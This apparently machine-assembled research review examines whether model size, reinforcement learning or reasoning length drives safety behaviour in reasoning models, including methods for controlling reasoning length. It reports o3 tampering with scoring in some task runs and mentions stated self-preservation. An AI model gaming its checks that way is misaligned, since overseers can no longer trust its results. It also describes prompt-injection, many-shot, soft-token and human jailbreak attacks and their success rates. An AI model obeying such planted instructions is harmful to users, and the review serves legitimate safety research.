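# Separating the effects of model size, reinforcement learning and reasoning length on AI safety behavior

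## Model size, reinforcement learning and reasoning length

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before its final answer. OpenAI's o1 made the idea widely known in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, the Qwen3 models and many others followed. A new reasoning model usually differs from its predecessor in several ways at once. It may be larger, meaning that it has more learned weights (parameters). It may have gone through more reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model generates attempts at a task and training shifts it towards the attempts that earn reward. It may also write more tokens (words and word fragments) before it answers.

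Any of these differences could change how safely the model behaves, and the remedy depends on which one did. If longer reasoning makes a model easier to attack, a user can ask for less of it, but if the extra RL is responsible, only the developer can fix the problem, by training the model again.

### How developers build a reasoning model

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this stage as generally needing large amounts of compute and data. Developers choose the parameter count before pretraining begins, and later training normally changes the values of the weights but not their number. Larger models usually get more pretraining compute, but a team can also use a lot of compute on a small model by training it for a long time on a lot of text. To make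 a smaller reasoning model, a team often trains a separate small model on text generated by a larger one, a procedure known as distillation.

A pretrained model continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers next train it on examples of good responses (supervised fine-tuning) and on people's or models' preferences between responses. Most safety training happens at this stage, when developers teach the model which requests to refuse and which instructions take priority. OpenAI also trains its o-series models to reason explicitly through written safety rules before answering, a method it calls deliberative alignment. Longer reasoning could make models trained this way safer by giving them more room to apply the rules.

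Then comes RL on tasks with checkable answers, mostly mathematics and code. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives an unusually full account. For its experimental model R1-Zero, the company skipped supervised fine-tuning and applied RL directly to a pretrained model. For each question the model produced 16 answers. A rule-based checker rewarded each answer for being correct and for keeping the reasoning in a marked-off block, and the algorithm then compared each answer with its siblings:

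$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$. Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely, and limits how much the model can change in one update. Over the run, accuracy on a hard mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Responses also grew steadily longer, although the reward had no term for length.

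The finished DeepSeek-R1 was trained in four stages: supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand curated examples of reasoning, RL, another round of supervised fine-tuning, and a second round of RL aimed partly at harmlessness. For the second round of RL, DeepSeek-AI trained a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. It added general instructions and preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on such rewards could lead the model to exploit them.

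Other developers order the training stages differently. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open model family, describes a reasoning version that goes through three stages of base training, then supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and finally RL. Some small reasoning models get no RL on checkable tasks and learn only from a larger model's written reasoning.

RL compute is the total computation spent on the RL stages of training, so it stops growing when the developer stops training. Updates on algebra problems and updates on harmful requests both count toward it, so two models with equal RL compute may have had very different amounts of safety training. Outsiders also can't infer RL compute from a model's performance. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimates that DeepSeek-R1's RL took about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, roughly 20% of the compute used to pretrain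 its base model. It estimates about 10²³ for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, under 1% of its pretraining compute. The Nvidia model achieved comparable benchmark scores with less RL compute partly because it had first learned from reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 generated.

Of the three factors, only reasoning length can still change after a model's release. It varies by prompt, and a model normally writes more reasoning tokens for a hard question than for an easy one. Users and experimenters can request or enforce a token budget in several ways, which have different side effects, but the model may not produce the requested length.

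### Which safety behaviors researchers measure

The most common measurement is how often a model refuses harmful requests. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025), the safety document for two models released in April 2025, reports the share of responses that do not violate OpenAI's content policy. On its harder test set, o3 scores 0.92, o4-mini 0.90 and o1 0.92. A model that refused everything would score 1, so OpenAI also reports how often each model complies with harmless requests that sound dangerous (0.84 for o3, 0.81 for o4-mini and 0.86 for o1). Jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a refusal, make the same test harder.

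Prompt injection attacks place instructions inside material the model was only meant to read, such as a web page or an email. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that get the response the attacker wants. Robustness is the remaining share. According to the Second Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), these success rates declined over time as methods for training models to resist attacks improved. However, the models in this trend also differ in many ways besides their resistance training.

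A third behavior is reward hacking, in which the model exploits flaws in a reward to get the score without doing the task. METR, a research nonprofit that tests frontier models, found attempts at this in roughly 1% of o3's task runs, but the rate varied widely by task. When asked to speed up a piece of graphics-processor code, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs.

Researchers also record stated self-preservation, meaning what a model writes when asked about its own shutdown or replacement. These statements can differ from the model's actions. For example, a model may write that it would rather keep running but do nothing to prevent a shutdown.

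### What changed between o1, o3 and o4-mini

Hallucination, the confident statement of something false, is more a reliability problem than one of the four behaviors above, but OpenAI's figures for it clearly show what goes wrong when people compare successive models. The April 2025 system card gives results on SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions, and PersonQA, which asks for publicly available facts about people.

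| Test | Measure | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Accuracy | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| SimpleQA | Hallucination rate | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| PersonQA | Accuracy | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| PersonQA | Hallucination rate | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.48 |

The newer and more capable o3 hallucinated about twice as often as o1 on PersonQA. OpenAI said that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", which produces more correct claims and more false ones, but that it needed more research to understand the cause. It expected o4-mini to do badly, since smaller models have less knowledge of the world and tend to hallucinate more.

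The table allows a rough check of the second explanation. Accuracy and hallucination rate do not add up to 1, so they are presumably shares of all questions, with the rest left unanswered. If so, o1 answered about 63 of every 100 PersonQA questions and o3 about 92. On net, o3 gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. So o3 did make more claims, but this does not explain why it answered questions that o1 left unanswered.

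A difference in safety behavior between o1 and o3 can't be attributed to a single cause, because several things changed at once. In *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini*, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had pushed "an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning". Epoch AI argues that this training compute is almost certainly RL compute. OpenAI's chart shows an early version of o1 scoring about 25% on a hard mathematics competition with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, which would be very unlikely if the chart also counted pretraining compute. So RL and reasoning length both increased. OpenAI also completely rebuilt its safety training data and used RL to train o3 and o4-mini to use tools. It has not published parameter counts for o1 or o3, so outsiders can't rule out a change in model size either.

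OpenAI's explanation for o4-mini looks simpler, because o4-mini is smaller than o3 and much less accurate. OpenAI's earlier post *Introducing SimpleQA* shows the same pattern in older models, where GPT-4o-mini and o1-mini answered fewer questions correctly than the larger GPT-4o and o1-preview. But a model that knows less does not have to state more falsehoods, since it can decline to answer. In the same comparison, the two reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, left questions unanswered more often than the two GPT-4o models.

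OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports an even sharper contrast on SimpleQA. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of questions correctly and o4-mini answered 24%. But o4-mini gave wrong answers to 75% of questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini to 26%, because o4-mini declined to answer only 1% and gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%. Size may well explain o4-mini's low accuracy, but it is a poor explanation for most of the model's errors without some account of why o4-mini so rarely declined to answer.

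*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argues that accuracy tests reward guessing. Tests that count only correct answers give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses always scores at least as well as one that abstains, and developers select models on such scores. The paper also derives a lower bound on errors after pretraining. In a stylized setting, the hallucination rate is at least about the fraction of training facts that appear exactly once in the data. Parameter count does not appear in that bound. If the explanation about scoring is right, part of the difference between o1, o3 and o4-mini could come from what their training and selection rewarded, which model size, amount of reinforcement learning and reasoning length do not capture.

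Comparing a reasoning model with the model it was trained from holds the parameter count constant. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, did this for a range of open models and found that the direction of the effect depended on the training recipe. DeepSeek-R1, trained with both RL and supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples, answered 28.5% of SimpleQA questions correctly, against 23.8% for DeepSeek-V3. This comparison is imperfect because R1 was trained from the base version of V3, which was too expensive to run. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, trained with RL alone, scored 1.8% on SimpleQA, down from 4.9% before RL, and 15.5% on TriviaQA, an easier set of factual questions, down from 45.4%. These figures are accuracies, so they do not separate wrong answers from missing ones.

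*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) measures false answers more directly and reports sharply higher hallucination on three benchmarks after large-scale training with RL or on long reasoning. A manual check of 200 samples traced most errors to faulty reasoning steps, and the paper suggests that the cause is a reward that depends only on the final answer. Both studies hold model size fixed, but training and reasoning length still change together.

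### Safety as a function of three quantities

A little notation makes the problem easier to state. Let S be a model's score on one safety test, N its parameter count, R its RL compute and L the average number of reasoning tokens it writes on that test. Then

$$S = f(N, R, L)$$

with everything else held fixed, including the training data, the reward, the tools and the wording of the prompts. The function f differs from one behavior to another: an increase in L that raises the refusal score may lower the score on another test.

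L is not independent of the other two. With B for the requested reasoning budget,

$$L = g(N, R, B)$$

The dependence on R is well supported, since R1-Zero's responses lengthened as RL went on. The budget also matters, even during training. When DeepSeek-AI doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens late in the run, both response length and accuracy jumped. The dependence on N is closer to an assumption. A larger model might need fewer steps to reach the same answer, or it might sustain longer chains of reasoning, and g allows either.

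Extra RL can therefore reach the safety score by two routes:

$$\frac{dS}{dR} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial R} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial L}\cdot\frac{\partial g}{\partial R}$$

The first term is the effect of the changed weights at an unchanged reasoning length. The second is the effect of RL through the longer reasoning it produces, so length is what statisticians call a mediator. An experiment that does not limit reasoning length measures the sum of the two terms, while one that holds length constant measures only the first. Because the terms can have opposite signs, two careful studies could disagree about whether RL harms safety and both be correct.

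Models A and B are invented examples. Model A has 30 billion parameters, one unit of RL compute and an average of 1,000 reasoning tokens, and it withstands 80% of prompt-injection attempts. Model B has 60 billion parameters, ten units of RL compute and an average of 4,000 reasoning tokens, and it withstands 88%. The developer announces an improvement of 8 percentage points. The table shows four explanations for the improvement, all of which fit the announced figure exactly, assuming for simplicity that the effects add up. The last two columns show the result each explanation predicts for two further experiments on Model B. One cuts its reasoning to 1,000 tokens. The other uses a copy of Model B saved after one unit of RL and makes it reason for 4,000 tokens.

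| Account | Size | RL at fixed length | Length | B at 1,000 tokens | Early copy of B at 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size did it | +8 | 0 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| RL did it | 0 | +8 | 0 | 88% | 80% |
| Length did it | 0 | 0 | +8 | 80% | 88% |
| RL did harm, the rest outweighed it | +5 | −3 | +6 | 82% | 91% |

Under the last account, the developer has released a model that would have been safer with less RL, and readers can't tell this from the headline number. Anyone who has access to the model and can control its reasoning length can test it with shorter reasoning, but that experiment cannot separate the first account from the second. Separating them requires the early copy, which developers rarely release.

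## How experimenters set the length of a model's reasoning

Every available method for changing the length of a model's reasoning, for instance to cut Model B's to 1,000 tokens, also changes the prompt, the text of the reasoning, the weights or the choice of answers to compare. Any of these changes may affect a safety score.

### Effort settings and requested budgets

Some developers build a control into the product. OpenAI's o-series models accept a reasoning effort of low, medium or high, and users of Anthropic's Claude models can switch extended reasoning off. Changing the effort setting leaves the question and the wording of the prompt unchanged, but the labels don't stand for token counts, and only the developer knows how the model was trained to respond to them. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), a study of tasks on which models do worse as they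 reason longer, could test each o-series model at only three effort settings, none of them zero, because reasoning can't be switched off in those models. OpenAI's interface reports the number of reasoning tokens, but no such count was available for Claude, so the study estimated it by running Claude's reasoning through o1's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens).

An experimenter can also ask for a length in the prompt. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, tried this on s1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model they had fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of reasoning. When the prompt stated an upper limit in tokens, the model stayed within it in two of five evaluation runs. It could not reliably count tokens, even after training to do so. Limiting the number of steps, at about 100 tokens each, worked in three of five runs. The model wrote longer steps when it was allowed fewer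 of them, so the total length barely changed. Telling it to think for a long time could lengthen its reasoning, but this does not control how much longer the reasoning gets.

These requests add text to the prompt, which is probably harmless on a mathematics test. But a prompt-injection test measures which instructions a model follows, and an emphatic order to use up 16,000 tokens adds another instruction.

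### Budget forcing

Muennighoff and colleagues preferred to intervene while the model is writing. Models like s1-32B produce a special marker when they finish reasoning and start their answer, and budget forcing works by controlling that marker:

1. The experimenter sets a maximum number of reasoning tokens, a minimum, or both.
2. The model reasons as usual while a program counts the tokens.
3. If the count reaches the maximum, the program inserts the end marker, optionally followed by "Final Answer:", and the model has to answer from whatever it has worked out so far.
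4. If the model tries to stop before the minimum, the program blocks the marker and appends "Wait", and the model carries on reasoning.

Appending "Wait" raised s1-32B's score on a 30-problem mathematics competition from 50.0% to 56.7%, a gain of two problems. The gains flattened out by the sixth "Wait", and blocking the end-of-thinking marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops. The inserted word may matter as well as the extra length. On 198 graduate-level science questions, the model scored 57.6% with no extension, 59.6% with "Wait", and 55.1% when the marker was blocked twice without adding a word. The two extended versions differ by only nine questions, so some of the gap could be noise.

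Cutting off a model's reasoning and extending it are very different interventions. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, tested them separately on the same 30 problems. Accuracy rose with the limit on reasoning length in all four models that could be cut off, including two that had never trained on long reasoning. This is probably because some problems need longer solutions than others, and those fail first as the limit drops. Such results show how much a model loses when its reasoning is cut off, but give little evidence about whether it would gain from reasoning longer than it normally does.

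The extensions did much less. In the four models other than s1-32B, between 70% and 99% of answers stayed the same after each "Wait", while s1-32B sometimes switched back and forth between a right and a wrong answer. Wu also found that some models kept reasoning when asked to stop. To get an early answer from them, Wu used a different system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's question) that demanded an answer with no reasoning. One model kept reasoning even then, and Wu dropped it from that part of the study. For the other models that needed the new prompt, the truncated runs differed from the full runs in their instructions as well as their length.

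A separate group, Wu, Xiang and colleagues, brought budget forcing into safety research in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025). They tested 12 open models with limits from 100 to 16,000 tokens. At 100 tokens, a reasoning model has probably done little more than restate the request, so a poor safety score could mean that brief reasoning is unsafe, or only that cutting reasoning off partway is. At the highest limits, much of the text may come after "Wait" has been inserted several times. The group also used the same repetition penalty at every budget. This penalty makes a model less likely to reuse tokens it has already written, and I expect it to distort long texts more than short ones.

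### Empty reasoning blocks

To score a model without reasoning, experimenters can start its response with the marker that opens the reasoning, followed immediately by the marker that closes it. The model then goes straight to its answer. Gema and colleagues did this with open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1. For Claude, they used the switch that turns reasoning off.

The model is then continuing from text that it did not write and that may have been rare in its training. It can also still reason in the visible answer, even with zero reasoning tokens. The prompt in this study also changed, with the no-reasoning version telling the model not to think and to answer directly, while the others told it to analyze the problem step by step. Going from 0 to 1,024 tokens therefore changed both the format and the task instructions, whereas going from 1,024 to 2,048 changed mainly the number of tokens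 requested.

Reasoning can also change the length of the final answer, which matters if the test penalizes long answers. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports that switching reasoning on lowered the pass rate on instructions that demand precision by 8.5 percentage points, but by only 1.6 to 2.3 points among pairs of answers with similar word counts. This matching discards the pairs in which reasoning changed the answer's length most, so the paper treats the smaller figures as "a robustness check rather than a causal estimate".

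### Training a model to obey a length instruction

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, object that budget forcing often cuts a model off in the middle of a step and that repeated continuation words produce rigid reasoning. Their alternative, length-controlled policy optimization, uses RL to teach a model to plan for the length it is given. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already been through RL on mathematics. To each training problem they added the sentence "Think for $n$ tokens", with $n$ drawn at random between 100 and 4,000, and they rewarded each response by

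$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - \alpha\,|n - n_y|$$

where $n_y$ is the number of tokens the model wrote and $\alpha$ is 0.0003. A correct answer that misses the target by 1,000 tokens earns 0.7, and a wrong answer that hits it exactly earns 0. The penalty outweighs correctness only when the model misses by more than about 3,300 tokens.

After 700 training steps this gave L1-Exact, which aims for the requested length. Another 120 steps gave L1-Max, which treats the number as a ceiling. Its reward for that mode is

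$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]\cdot \text{clip}\big(\alpha\,(n - n_y) + 0.5,\; 0,\; 1\big)$$

where clip keeps the value between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 0.5 if it lands exactly on the ceiling, more if it is shorter and less if it runs over. A wrong answer earns nothing at any length.

On mathematics, L1-Exact's average response length was within about 3% of the requested length. This understates the typical error, because responses that are too long cancel out responses that are too short. The root-mean-square error, which avoids this cancellation, was 18%. Control was looser outside mathematics, with average errors of 21% on general reasoning and 41% on general knowledge. Aggarwal and Welleck did not test safety prompts, but these are also far from the training problems, so I expect control to be loose there too.

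With a limit of 512 or 1,024 tokens, L1 scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher on mathematics than the model it came from did under budget forcing. This suggests that interrupting the model's reasoning causes some of the loss of accuracy when budget forcing sets a short limit. L1's extra training may also have made it better at brief reasoning, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

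The method uses RL, which changes the model's weights. Comparing L1 at 512 tokens with L1 at 2,048 holds the weights fixed, but the resulting curve may not describe the original model. A longer budget also changed the mixture of reasoning as well as the amount. Words associated with self-correction and checking were about twice as frequent in 4,096-token outputs as in 512-token ones.

### The controlled, natural and cautioned setups

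Gema and colleagues dealt with these trade-offs by running their tasks in three ways.

- **Controlled.** The system prompt states a budget, adds a keyword such as "think harder" or "ultrathink", and orders the model to use all of its tokens. The o-series models get their effort settings instead. Each question runs three times at each budget.
- **Natural.** The prompt asks for step-by-step analysis and does not mention a budget. The model answers each question five times, and the researchers rank the five responses by length. They then average all the shortest responses, all the second-shortest, and so on up to the longest.
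- **Cautioned.** The prompt states a budget of between 1,024 and 16,384 tokens but tells the model that it need not use all of it.

In the controlled setup, the correlation between the requested budget and the number of tokens written was positive but modest, and the relationship was not always linear. The researchers therefore grouped responses by requested budget and plotted each group's score against its average length. Every question receives every budget, so the groups contain the same questions. Drug trials similarly compare patients by assigned treatment, since those who finish a course may differ from those who stop. However, a tenfold difference in requested tokens may produce a much smaller difference in reasoning length, which can make a real effect of length look weak.

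The choice of setup can reverse a result. On one set of logic puzzles, accuracy rose with reasoning length for four of nine models in the controlled setup but fell for all nine in the natural setup.

### Hard questions and bad starts

The natural setup ranks responses within each question because pooling all the responses can be misleading. Suppose a safety test has 100 plainly harmful requests and 100 borderline ones, and a model answers each ten times. The borderline requests are harder to judge, so the model usually reasons longer about them and gets them wrong more often. Pooling the responses would then link longer reasoning to more errors, even though length has no effect on safety in this example.

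| Requests | Short responses | Unsafe | Long responses | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful | 900 | 18 (2%) | 100 | 2 (2%) |
| Borderline | 200 | 40 (20%) | 800 | 160 (20%) |
| All | 1,100 | 58 (5.3%) | 900 | 162 (18%) |

Within each kind of request, short and long responses are equally safe. In the pooled row, long responses look more than three times as dangerous because most of them are responses to borderline requests. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this problem in their own data in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study of how consistent models' errors are. They write that sorting questions by reasoning length "implicitly selects for task difficulty".

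The bias can also go in the opposite direction. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that models often write too much reasoning for simple problems and too little for complex ones. A researcher can't correct for the bias without knowing which pattern a given model follows.

Comparing several responses to the same question removes the problem, since the question is equally hard every time. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, did this for ten models with 16 responses per question. For response $i$ to question $q$, they subtracted the question's average from both the length and the score:

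$$\tilde{L}_{qi} = L_{qi} - \bar{L}_q \qquad \tilde{S}_{qi} = S_{qi} - \bar{S}_q$$

Anything that is the same for all 16 responses, including the question's difficulty, cancels out. Correlating the two remainders showed that, for most models, the shorter responses to a question were more often correct.

Feng and colleagues left out questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong, which give no information about the effect of length. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) likewise reports that length matters mainly for questions a model solves some of the time. On a safety test, nearly all the information about the effect of length would therefore come from prompts that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers.

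But responses to the same question can still differ in ways that affect both length and outcome. A model that starts in the wrong direction may spend thousands of tokens trying to recover and still fail. The wrong start then causes both the length and the failure, and cutting the response short would not have prevented the failure. For example, suppose a model answers one borderline request 100 times. In 40 responses it begins by misreading the request as legitimate. Of these, 30 are long and 10 are short, and half of each group are unsafe. In the other 60 it reads the request correctly. Of these, 20 are long and 40 are short, and 10% of each group are unsafe. Overall, 17 of the 50 long responses are unsafe (34%), compared with 9 of the 50 short ones (18%). Ranking the responses by length therefore shows a clear trend, even though the question is the same and length has no effect on safety.

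There is decent evidence that this happens in mathematics. Muennighoff and colleagues sampled s1-32B repeatedly until each response was under a chosen length, which took an average of 655 tries per response at the tightest limit. Accuracy fell as they raised the limit, whereas under budget forcing it rose with length on the same problems. They suggest that the short responses were mostly ones in which the model was on the right track from the start. *Re²* (2026) reports the same negative correlation between length and accuracy across 128 responses per problem and offers a similar explanation. It also reports that the model was often much less accurate when continuing from partial reasoning than when starting afresh, and that the drop grew with the length of the partial reasoning.

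Feng and colleagues edited the reasoning itself. They took responses that had ended in a wrong answer, deleted one failed attempt from the reasoning, and let the model continue from there. For DeepSeek-R1, deleting the first failed attempt raised accuracy from 21% to 29%, and deleting the last raised it from 10% to 24%. So failed attempts harm later reasoning as well as making the response longer. Because the experiment used only responses with wrong answers, it doesn't measure how much failed attempts matter when the model reaches the right answer.

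Hägele and colleagues split the responses to each question at the median length. Error consistency differed much more between the longer and shorter halves than it did when they requested bigger budgets. If length alone were responsible, I'd expect the two differences to be closer, although requesting bigger budgets may have changed the actual length too little.

### The methods compared

| Method | What it holds fixed | What it disturbs |
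|---|---|---|
| Built-in effort setting | Question and prompt wording | Whatever the developer tied to the setting, which outsiders can't inspect |
| Budget requested in the prompt | Question and weights | Prompt wording; the length obtained may be far from the request |
| Cutting reasoning off at a limit | Question, weights and the reasoning before the cut | Leaves work unfinished; some models also need a different prompt |
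| Appending "Wait" | Question, weights and the reasoning up to the model's first attempt to stop | Inserts text the model didn't choose; can cause loops and changes of answer |
| Empty reasoning block | Question and weights | Starts the response unnaturally; often comes with a changed prompt |
| Training to obey a length (L1) | Question, and the weights when comparing L1 with itself | Weights, compared with the original model; adds a sentence to the prompt |
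| Ranking responses to one question | Question, prompt and weights | Leaves the text alone, but early mistakes can drive both length and outcome |

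## Resistance to attack in the o1 models as reasoning grows longer

The idea that longer reasoning makes a model harder to attack comes mainly from one OpenAI study, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) attacked o1-preview, o1-mini and o1-v, a variant of o1 that accepts images, at many amounts of reasoning. On several tasks the attacks almost stopped working once the models reasoned for long enough, but on others more reasoning made little difference.

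The standard defense against such attacks is adversarial training, in which a developer trains the model on attacked inputs:

$$\min_{M}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{t \in T}\ \text{loss}\big(M(t(x)),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here $M$ is the model, $x$ an input, $y$ the correct response, and $T$ the set of changes an attacker could make to the input without changing the correct response. Training optimizes the model against the worst change in $T$. The developer has to specify $T$ beforehand, but nobody can list every way of phrasing a jailbreak. Zaremba and colleagues did no adversarial training for the tasks they studied and gave the models no information about the attacks. They increased reasoning the same way OpenAI does to improve answers to ordinary questions.

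### A grid of attacker effort and reasoning

Most of the experiments fill in a grid. One axis is the attacker's effort $a$ and the other is the compute $c$ that the model spends on reasoning. Each cell holds $p(a, c)$, the share of responses in which the attacker got the result it wanted. Effort means something different for each kind of attack:

- A many-shot attack fills part of the prompt with examples of the behavior the attacker wants. Effort is the number of tokens.
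- An attacking program, built from language models, revises its attempt after each failure. Effort is the number of attempts, up to 25.
- A soft-token attack needs access to the model's weights and optimizes the numerical vectors that the model receives in place of words. Effort is the number of vectors, the number of optimization steps or the size the vectors may reach.
- A web-page attack plants instructions in a page that the model reads. Effort is the number of planted instructions.

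The researchers used different combinations of attacks on five groups of tasks.

| Task | What the model should do | When the attacker succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Solve a problem and ignore a marked passage written by the attacker | The model answers 42, the correct answer plus 1, or 7 times the correct answer |
| Rule following | Keep to clear rules from OpenAI's specification for its models | The model breaks a rule |
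| Web browsing | Answer a factual question using a web page | The model writes "COMPROMISED" |
| Misuse prompts | Refuse requests that violate content policy | A grading model judges that the response helps with the misuse |
| Images | Name the object in a picture | The model names the wrong object |

Human testers also attacked o1-preview. For them, and for the images, the researchers varied only the amount of reasoning.

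### Where attacks stopped working

The clearest results come from the many-shot attacks on mathematics. The three problem types were addition, multiplication and a set of harder problems, and each had three possible attacker goals, which gives nine grids per model. In all of them, longer attacks succeeded more often. For any fixed length of attack, the success rate tended to zero as reasoning grew. (The paper's text describes the sums as two-digit and its figure captions describe them as four-digit. The examples it prints have two digits.)

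In one printed response, the model used its extra reasoning to resist an attack containing 22 examples that all ended in the answer 42. It considered following the pattern, then noted that the examples were inside the passage it had to ignore, and correctly multiplied 66 by 53.

For web browsing, the researchers took questions from SimpleQA, supplied a page containing the answer, and planted instructions in the page. More reasoning reduced the attack success rate to zero in most settings. In a second version, the model received a series of pages with the attack in the last one. The success rate again approached zero once reasoning compute passed a certain level, and raising the number of planted instructions from 1 to 256 did not help the attacker much. Browsing is closer to how people use AI agents, but this attacker only wanted the model to write one odd word. A model might find an instruction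 to forward an email harder to recognize as an attack, because it could look like part of an assistant's normal work.

Soft tokens give an attacker far more power than anyone has through a normal interface. With enough unrestricted vectors, the success rate came close to 100%, so the researchers also ran a version that capped the vectors' size. Longer reasoning helped on nearly all the tasks, although the model struggled when the problem was hard and the attacker's goal was easy. Longer reasoning is also little use if an attack can make the model give a final answer that contradicts it. In one successful attack, o1 reached the right answer, 259, and noted that it should ignore the marked text, but then answered 42.

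These results all hold the attacker's effort fixed, but real attackers can try harder. A defender would want to know how much $c$ must grow to offset a doubling of $a$. The paper plots this trade-off but does not estimate it.

### Where attack success first rose

When the attacker wanted the model to give 7 times the correct answer, the attack failed at very low compute. Its success rate rose as reasoning grew, then fell towards zero. Zaremba and colleagues believe that with very little reasoning the model could not carry out the attacker's instructions. It has to find the correct answer and then multiply it by 7, whereas answering 42 requires no calculation.

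Attacks can therefore have a low success rate at short reasoning lengths because the model is unable to do the task the attacker asks for, rather than because it resists. More reasoning would appear to make the model less safe in an experiment that covered only the rising part of this curve, and safer in one that covered only the falling part. The same problem could affect any test in which the attacker asks for something difficult.

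### Clear rules and ambiguous ones

The results for misuse prompts depend on the attack. Against a fixed set of 35 known jailbreaks, applied to 60 requests that violate OpenAI's policies, o1 models became more robust almost steadily as they reasoned more. The score is strict because, for each request, it averages only the worst 10% of responses to the 35 jailbreaks.

The many-shot attack succeeded less than 5% of the time on the original requests. On a reworded set it succeeded up to 25% of the time, and more reasoning did not appear to help the models resist it. The attacking program was more effective, finding a successful attack within a few attempts at every level of reasoning.

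Zaremba and colleagues explain this by distinguishing unambiguous tasks from ambiguous ones. A task is unambiguous if there is a simple way to tell whether the attacker succeeded, as with arithmetic, rule following and the browsing test. On the browsing test, human judges agreed perfectly with the automatic grader. A task is ambiguous if people often disagree about whether a response breaks the rules. Misuse prompts are ambiguous because the same information may be general knowledge in one context and practical help in another.

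They compare the distinction to a legal system, in which a constitution and laws define what is allowed and judges apply them. Their study measures how well a model does as a judge when it has more time to think. An attack that exploits a loophole in the law will still succeed, even if the judge is careful.

The paper's printed samples support this account. In one, a reworded question about plagiarism drew an answer describing common practices, such as copying text without attribution. The grader marked this as help with wrongdoing, but the researchers found nothing illegal in it on rereading. Similarly, the attacking program often turned a harmful request into one that the policy allows. The grader then compared the response with the original request and counted a failure.

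If that is what happened, the flat results are partly a measurement problem. The model may have followed its policy correctly, so more reasoning should not have changed its answer. These results therefore give little evidence about whether longer reasoning helps a model refuse requests that clearly break the rules. The researchers also offered this explanation after looking at the samples. A firmer test would have judges rate each request's ambiguity first, then check whether reasoning helps less as ambiguity rises. The rule-following task comes closest to this test, since the attacker had the same freedom as with misuse prompts but the rule was clear. The paper lists it among the tasks on which attack success fell. But the test set is internal to OpenAI, so outsiders can't check how clear its rules are.

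The distinction is less reassuring for a company deploying a model, because attackers choose their requests and can look for places where the policy is vague.

### Human attackers

The experiment with human testers used real content policies on erotic content, illicit behavior, extremism and self-harm. Forty people attacked o1-preview at five requested levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they were facing, until they had 20 successful prompts for each level. The researchers then tried each successful prompt at the other four levels, so each level was tested on 80 prompts that had worked at another level.

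| Requested level of reasoning | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Testers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest. The middle three levels are indistinguishable. If every attempt at a given level had the same chance of success, an average based on 20 successes would have a standard error of a little over a fifth of its value, or about 2.5 attempts at level 1 and 5 at level 5. The difference between levels 1 and 5 is then about two standard errors, which is decent but not overwhelming evidence of a real difference.

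The test with prompts from other levels has a flaw that favors the paper's conclusion. Level 1 was tested on prompts that had worked against levels 2 to 5, while level 5 was tested on prompts that had worked against levels 1 to 4. If a model that reasons longer takes a stronger prompt to break, level 1 had a harder test than level 5. Even so, transfers stopped falling noticeably after level 3, and testers could still break the model at every level, a much weaker result than the near-zero rates on arithmetic.

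### Altered images

Zaremba and colleagues measured how often o1-v labelled images correctly in three sets. One of them, Attack-Bard, contains images that other researchers had altered slightly to fool Google's Bard. Zaremba and colleagues report that more reasoning consistently improved robustness on this set. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that the improvement was small. The attack success rate fell from 46% to 39% and had levelled off by the highest level of reasoning shown. Attack-Bard has 200 images, so the drop amounts to about 14 images.

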